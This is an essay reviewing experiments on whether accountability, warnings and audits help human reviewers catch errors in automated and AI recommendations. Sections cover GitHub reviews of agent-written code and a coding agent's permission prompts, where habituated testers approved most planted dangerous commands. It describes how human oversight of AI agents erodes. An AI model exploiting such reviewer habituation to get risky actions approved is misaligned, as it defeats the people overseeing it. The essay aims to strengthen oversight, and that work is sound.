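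In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who read that an AI was "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read that it was "80% correct". The experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, though that may be true. Telling people anything specific about how often the AI fails may be enough.

The third experiment, which used the same warning as the second, was less encouraging because warned participants followed the AI's bad recommendations nearly as often as unwarned ones. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning may well have helped a bit, but it didn't solve the problem. People in the third experiment who had no AI misclassified only 4% of these samples, which shows that nearly everyone could have got them right.

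Over all 60 samples, people working without the AI made about two mistakes, while people with the AI made about four, whether or not anyone had warned them. But people without the AI made more errors on one kind of sample that the AI always got right, 13% compared with 3% to 5%.

Warned participants in the third experiment also seemed to copy fewer of the AI's mistakes after it was off, which Vicente and Matute see as protection against learning its bias. Unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. As with the recruiters, this doesn't show that warned participants did better than unwarned ones. Their error rates were 15% and 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

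Students in the first experiment who had read nothing about the machine's accuracy guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either other group's guess. They knew it made mistakes but still accepted many of them, so a warning must do more than tell people how often the machine fails. Perhaps the warning made people think about errors while they were looking at a sample, rather than only when someone asked.

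The model of a self-interested reviewer may explain why a warning might still do more than a threat. The reviewer checks a recommendation when p × d × a × L is greater than c. A warning raises p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, while accountability raises a, the chance that someone traces the error to them, or L, what they would lose. If the reviewer thinks only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and d is 0.8, a is 0.9 and L is 100, checking is worth 0.07, far less than c, which is 1. Doubling L raises this only to 0.14, but a warning that persuades the reviewer that one recommendation in 50 is wrong raises it to 1.44.

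By the same reasoning, a warning would do little for a reviewer who already knows that the machine often fails but expects no consequences. Warnings and accountability might therefore work best together. Neither Kupfer and colleagues nor Vicente and Matute gave anyone both messages, so their studies didn't test this.

### Looking good to an interviewer

Accountability can change how people work with a machine without helping them find its mistakes. Wilkins had students play a 16-minute hospital game alongside a computer agent. Each side ran its own hospital and scored a point for every patient it treated. Players could lend a doctor, nurse or surgeon to the agent, which tended to share about as much as the player did.

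Half of the students read that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that a hard drive had failed and that nobody was collecting their data. The experimenter left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make the story believable. This comparison is cleverer than most because the second group had little reason to expect any evaluation.

| Average over 20 students in each group | Expected an interview | Thought nobody was recording |
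|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients the agent treated | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |
| Reported effort (0 to 7) | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Students who expected an interview lent the agent about 50% more staff than those who didn't. As a result, the agent treated more patients and the students treated fewer. The total rose slightly, but that could easily be due to chance. Students who expected an interview didn't report working any harder.

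Wilkins thinks the accountable students were more engaged with the whole system and put its needs ahead of their own. That may be right, but they may also have expected generosity to be easier to explain to an expert than selfishness. The instructions didn't hint at which strategy was better, but people can guess what an interviewer will approve of. This kind of self-protection, which sceptics expect, did no harm here, but it could if the interviewer seemed to approve of cooperating with the computer and the computer was wrong. The agent in this game made no recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether accountability would have helped anyone notice a bad one.

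The students also rated how prepared they were to justify their decisions. Those who expected an interview gave slightly lower ratings than those who didn't, though the difference was not significant. The question may have been a poor measure of accountability, because students who expected an expert to interview them had more reason to worry about their answers than students who thought no record existed.

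### Following the machine when it confirms a prejudice

A reviewer may accept or reject a machine's advice depending on whom it concerns. Suppose software wrongly predicts that two teachers will perform badly, and one of them belongs to a minority group. An official who rejects only the prediction about the other teacher catches half of the errors, but the remaining error harms the teacher who was already more likely to suffer from prejudice.

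Busuioc and Alon-Barkat looked for this kind of selective acceptance in the Netherlands. In one study of 904 participants in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear in a later study of 1,345 civil servants. That study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but they could also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

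If the scandal did make the difference, it might have worked as a public warning about errors, or as a reminder that officials may have to answer for how they use an algorithm. A survey taken after the event can't separate these explanations. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe an experiment that could help separate them. It repeats their earlier design, but randomly makes some participants accountable before they decide. The abstract gives the design and the hypothesis but no results.

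Such an experiment has to measure acceptance for each group of teachers as well as overall. If people follow bad advice about minority teachers 60% of the time and about other teachers 40% of the time, accountability might reduce these figures to 50% and 30%. People would then catch more of the machine's errors but be just as selective, because the gap between the groups would still be 20 percentage points.

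### Why money at stake is not accountability

Some researchers raise the stakes by paying people for right answers, which is easier than arranging an interview. A bonus may make people more careful, but nobody will ask them to explain their decisions, so they have no reason to imagine a critic's objections or try to please one. Experiments with bonuses therefore can't test whether accountability makes people more self-critical, as its supporters hope, or more likely to conform, as sceptics fear.

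A bonus can also be a weak incentive to check an accurate machine. A reviewer who earns $1 for each right decision in 100 cases would earn $95 by copying a machine that is right in 95 of them. Checking every case would earn $99 if it caught four of the five errors and introduced no new ones, but the extra $4 is only 4 cents per check. An auditor who examined the five cases the machine got wrong could make each missed error much worse for the reviewer than losing a dollar.

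Money can even discourage scrutiny, as it did with the loan officers in Chan's study, who avoided the AI's explanations when their bonus depended on repayment. So whether or not a bonus improves error detection, the result isn't strong evidence about whether accountability does.

### The experiments side by side

The best evidence that accountability helps people catch machine errors still comes from a 2000 experiment with students in a flight simulator. The experiments with pilots and would-be recruiters found no clear benefit, but each has features that could have hidden one. A trial registered in India varies people's trust in an AI and their accountability separately, which could help show whether people miss errors because they believe the machine or because they don't expect to answer for the result.

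| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect on effort | Effect on error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Students had to answer for overall performance or decision accuracy | More checking | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Mosier and colleagues | Some airline pilots were accountable | No significant effect on performance | No significant effect |
| Mosier and colleagues, later comparison | Nothing; some pilots said they felt accountable | More double-checking | Fewer errors, but cause unknown |
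| Shah and Bliss | Some students were accountable | Unclear | The worse aid no longer led to more errors |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Message about responsibility | No significant increase | No significant improvement in choices |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Warning about errors | More pages opened in places | No significant improvement in choices |
| Vicente and Matute | Warning about errors | Unclear | Fewer bad recommendations followed in two experiments, little difference in the third |
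| Wilkins | Students expected an interview | No significant difference in reported effort | Not tested |

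## Whether the effect lasts, and whether people should answer for results or method

The students who caught more of an aid's errors when they were accountable were tested in a single session, but a clerk may review the same software's recommendations for years. People in an experiment are usually alert, partly because the task is new and partly because someone is watching. Both influences tend to weaken over time, while every correct recommendation gives people another reason to think checking is a waste of effort.

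A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a run of identical results, the chance of an error after n correct recommendations in a row is 1/(n + 2), or about 5% after 20 recommendations and 1% after 100. The self-interested reviewer whose errors are easy to trace gains from checking only while the chance of an error is above about 1.4%, and so would stop after 70 correct recommendations. Doubling the penalty would postpone this to 142, which adds less than four days of checking at 20 cases a day.

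If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer should keep checking. But about a third of reviewers would find no errors in their first 70 cases, partly because checks miss some, and those who then stopped checking would rarely find any later. An experiment with 50 cases would end before these reviewers stopped, so researchers might conclude that accountability works.

A short experiment could also miss a benefit. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that people deciding whether to persist with a failing project search for information in a less one-sided way when they have to justify their method, but that this effect takes time.

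### What a first failure teaches

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how people's use of an aid changes with experience. They put engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and students could check its diagnosis by opening readings from the tanks and valves. The researchers told them the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

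In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. Eighteen of them (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

Over the two hours, the students sensibly cut back on checking by opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. They still opened more than 90% of the necessary ones. Yet 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Students who noticed the error spent longer on each reading than usual, apparently because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

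A second experiment, with 88 students, varied how long they had used the aid and whether it had already failed once. The table shows how many accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept its final mistake. Longer experience made no significant difference, and among students who had never seen a failure, those with more experience did slightly better. This is some evidence against the idea that each correct recommendation makes people more careless. But 20 diagnoses over two hours is very little experience, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years.

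Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered as the aid got later faults right, but their checking didn't decline in the same way. Over the whole session, these students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who hadn't seen a failure. An employer who surveyed only trust might have wrongly concluded that the failure's effect on checking was fading.

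The researchers also stopped the simulation right after students responded to the final diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but the flow had been much lower. An auditor who saw only a record of their clicks would have found nothing wrong with any of the five. Neither experiment made some students more accountable than others, so the experiments can't show whether expecting to be questioned would have made people look properly.

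### Reviewing AI-written code

Software projects provide longer records of how reviewers behave. When an AI coding agent proposes a change to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, a person can review the change before the project adopts it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 such reviews from the first seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes.

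| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after many good experiences. The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. Approval of agents' code was also more closely related to the reviewer's experience than to the date, which makes it less likely that the agents had simply improved. However, people may learn with experience which jobs to give an agent, and so receive better code to review.

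The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so good code will get few comments even from someone who reads every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they can't tell whether reviewers were missing more errors or had fewer to find.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of the same reviewers' comments and found no decline in quality. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. The share containing a question, an instruction or a block of code barely changed, from 73% to 71%. This is some evidence against the idea that the reviewers had stopped thinking. But a reviewer who skims nine changes and reads the tenth carefully could still leave excellent comments on the tenth.

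Coding agents may also ask for permission while they work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate could be appropriate. To test how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

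Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like habituation, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. But testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so habituation can't be the main reason they failed. They were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the permission requests mattered, which may help explain why being watched had so little effect.

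Anthropic used these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or the check, so the comparison doesn't show how well either distinguished commands that should be blocked from those that should be allowed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more encouraging about experienced users. People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to intervening when they saw a reason to. Not every interruption was a sign of scrutiny, though. Users most often interrupted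 to supply missing information or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

None of this research compared more accountable reviewers with less accountable ones. GitHub reviews are public, so the 400 reviewers had some reason to expect criticism if they approved bad code. Approvals rose anyway, but they might have risen faster if the reviews had been private.

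### When the watching stops

Hospitals have a longer record of how people behave when they know their employer is checking. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined a system that recorded whether individual staff washed their hands. It covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

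Hand-washing increased at first and then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years it had returned to its level in the first month of the project. The researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear. The effect of accountability can therefore fade but still last far longer than any laboratory experiment.

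Staats and colleagues found that in hospital units that stopped monitoring individuals, hand-washing fell below its level before the monitoring began. Perhaps staff had come to wash their hands because they were being monitored, and had lost some of their own reasons for doing it. If so, a temporary audit could leave people feeling less responsible than they did before it.

Hand-washing is also easier to monitor than scrutiny. Washing removes germs even if the nurse is thinking about something else, whereas Manzey's students opened the right readings without taking them in. A reviewer could record just as many checks for years while paying less and less attention.

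Solomon, Hall and Muir (2022), in *When and Why Bias Suppression Is Difficult to Sustain*, studied what happens when accountability rises or falls between two similar decisions. They examined chief executives of large American companies and justices of the US Supreme Court, then ran two experiments. People recalled real managerial decisions in one and imagined themselves in a scenario in the other.

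People who had set aside their biases while highly accountable tended to reverse their decisions when accountability fell, while those who had indulged a bias under low accountability tended to stick with it when accountability rose. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) gives the example of a manager who avoids favouring a friend while highly accountable but favours them once accountability falls, and another who favours a friend from the start and continues even after becoming highly accountable.

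Solomon and colleagues attribute the reversals to regret, because people who have overruled their own preference wonder what would have happened if they had followed it. Managers who act on a bias may instead feel proud of a decision they believe was right. This suggests employers should make reviewers accountable from their first day, since an audit introduced after a scandal would reach people whose habits have already formed.

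But the comparison with machine errors is loose. Someone who copies a recommendation to save time isn't favouring a friend, and may have no strong view to suppress. The experiments also relied on what people remembered or imagined. The most plausible parallel is a reviewer who has approved hundreds of recommendations without checking them. To start checking properly, they might have to admit that their earlier approvals were careless.

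### The older case against judging people by results

An employer who wants to keep people accountable for years has to decide whether to judge their results or their process. Researchers have mostly recommended judging the process. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw linked accountability for outcomes to greater commitment to sunk costs (money or effort already spent that can't be recovered), according to a review by Chang and colleagues. A manager judged on whether a project succeeds has a reason to spend more on rescuing it. Giving up is easier to defend when the manager is judged on their reasoning.

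In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates linked outcome accountability to less complex thinking. They compared this kind of accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without explaining how to hit the ball. A reviewer whose employer demands fewer errors is in the same position if nobody explains what the software tends to get wrong.

Process accountability has limits too. In the three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), it improved judgement more than outcome accountability did in relatively simple tasks, but not in more complex ones. In the complex tasks, the meaning of one fact depended on others, much as a hospital letter changes what a disability claimant's missed appointments mean. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither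 judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann and colleagues, also tested process accountability and found that people who had to justify their judgements made no fewer errors.

Chang and colleagues object that nearly all the older experiments lasted a single session. The experiments also used fairly stable tasks in which good methods reliably led to good results, and participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

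### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues therefore tested accountability in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, and to work alone or in teams.

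All three groups took the same 90-minute training in forecasting. Outcome-accountable forecasters then received accuracy scores as questions closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it reflected behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and opening news stories. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. Hybrid forecasters were held equally accountable for accuracy and process.

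The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast.

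| Comparison | Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Outcome | 0.277 |
| Main experiment | Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Main experiment | Process | 0.330 |
| Separate group of forecasters | Outcome | 0.282 |
| Separate group of forecasters | None | 0.411 |

Cohen's d expresses such differences relative to how much scores vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People accountable for outcomes did better than people with no accountability (d = 0.49) and people accountable for process (d = 0.23). People under hybrid accountability also did better than those accountable for process (d = 0.15).

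The largest of these differences is also the hardest to interpret. Forecasters with no accountability received no feedback, so the others may have done better because they could learn from their scores. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned people to these groups at random. The no-accountability group had no training either, but that probably matters less, because training made no significant difference among outcome-accountable forecasters. The result fits the view that accountability improves judgement, but feedback may explain some or all of the difference.

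The comparison between outcome and process accountability is stronger because the assignment was random. Among individuals, the average gap was small, at about 0.02 on the Brier scale. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but outcome-accountable forecasters were more accurate on later ones, so a one-day version of the experiment might have found no difference. Individual hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as outcome-accountable ones throughout.

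Dropout could explain some of the growth. Among forecasters working alone, 22% of those accountable for process dropped out, compared with 14% of those accountable for outcomes. It isn't clear which way this would bias the result, because those who left may have been the weakest forecasters or the most frustrated.

Chang and colleagues suggest that standard methods help beginners but later discourage them from trying anything new. In every group, people who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate, yet the group scored on good process was the least accurate of the three. Opening news stories may be a better sign of good forecasting when people do it out of curiosity than when they do it for points. The researchers limited deliberate gaming by not revealing exactly which behaviour counted. Feedback may matter too, because forecasters scored on process learned how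 events turned out but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season.

Process accountability did have one clear advantage, in sharing knowledge. Forecasters who read a participant's reasons revised their own predictions after 10.6% of readings when the writer was process-accountable, 9.9% when hybrid-accountable and 8.2% when outcome-accountable. In all three groups, about 85% of these revisions improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar. For every 1,000 readings, process accountability therefore produced about 24 more revisions than outcome accountability, of which about 20 were improvements.

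### When nobody finds out who was right

Every tournament question had a clear answer that forecasters learned within months. Many people who review a machine's output never learn whether they were right. If a man whose disability payments stop by mistake doesn't appeal, the reviewer may never hear of the error. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't learn whether that person would have returned to court. A flaw in a program may surface a year later, after the reviewer has left the company.

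Outcome accountability then depends heavily on luck, and punishing known failures would often punish the wrong person. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases a year, 20 of which contain a machine error. The better reviewer catches 16 of the errors and the worse one catches 10. If each missed error has a 10% chance of being discovered, the better reviewer has a 34% chance of at least one known failure, while the worse one has a 35% chance of having none.

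Process accountability doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it is more practical than outcome accountability when feedback is rare. But it has to test whether reviewers understood the evidence as well as whether they opened it. Asking Manzey's students what the nitrogen flow was would have revealed when they had opened a reading without taking it in, which their clicks could not show.

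A detailed checklist is also less useful than it might seem. Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best where standard practices reliably produce good results, but they note that those jobs are the easiest to automate. The reviewer may be left with cases for which good rules are hard to write.

An employer could provide the missing feedback by adding test cases with known answers, including some wrong recommendations, to reviewers' work and telling them the same day how they did. This would measure how many errors they catch and how many good recommendations they reject. It would also give them early experience of failure, which helped Manzey's students. The test needn't put anyone at risk. Anthropic, for example, changed only the text its testers saw and never ran the dangerous command.

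However, planted errors can only imitate mistakes that the employer already knows about. A reviewer might become very good at spotting them and still miss a kind of error that nobody has anticipated. Written reasons could help with unanticipated errors. If one reviewer explains that the software treats a hospital stay as a missed appointment, the others know to look for that mistake, and someone can fix the software.
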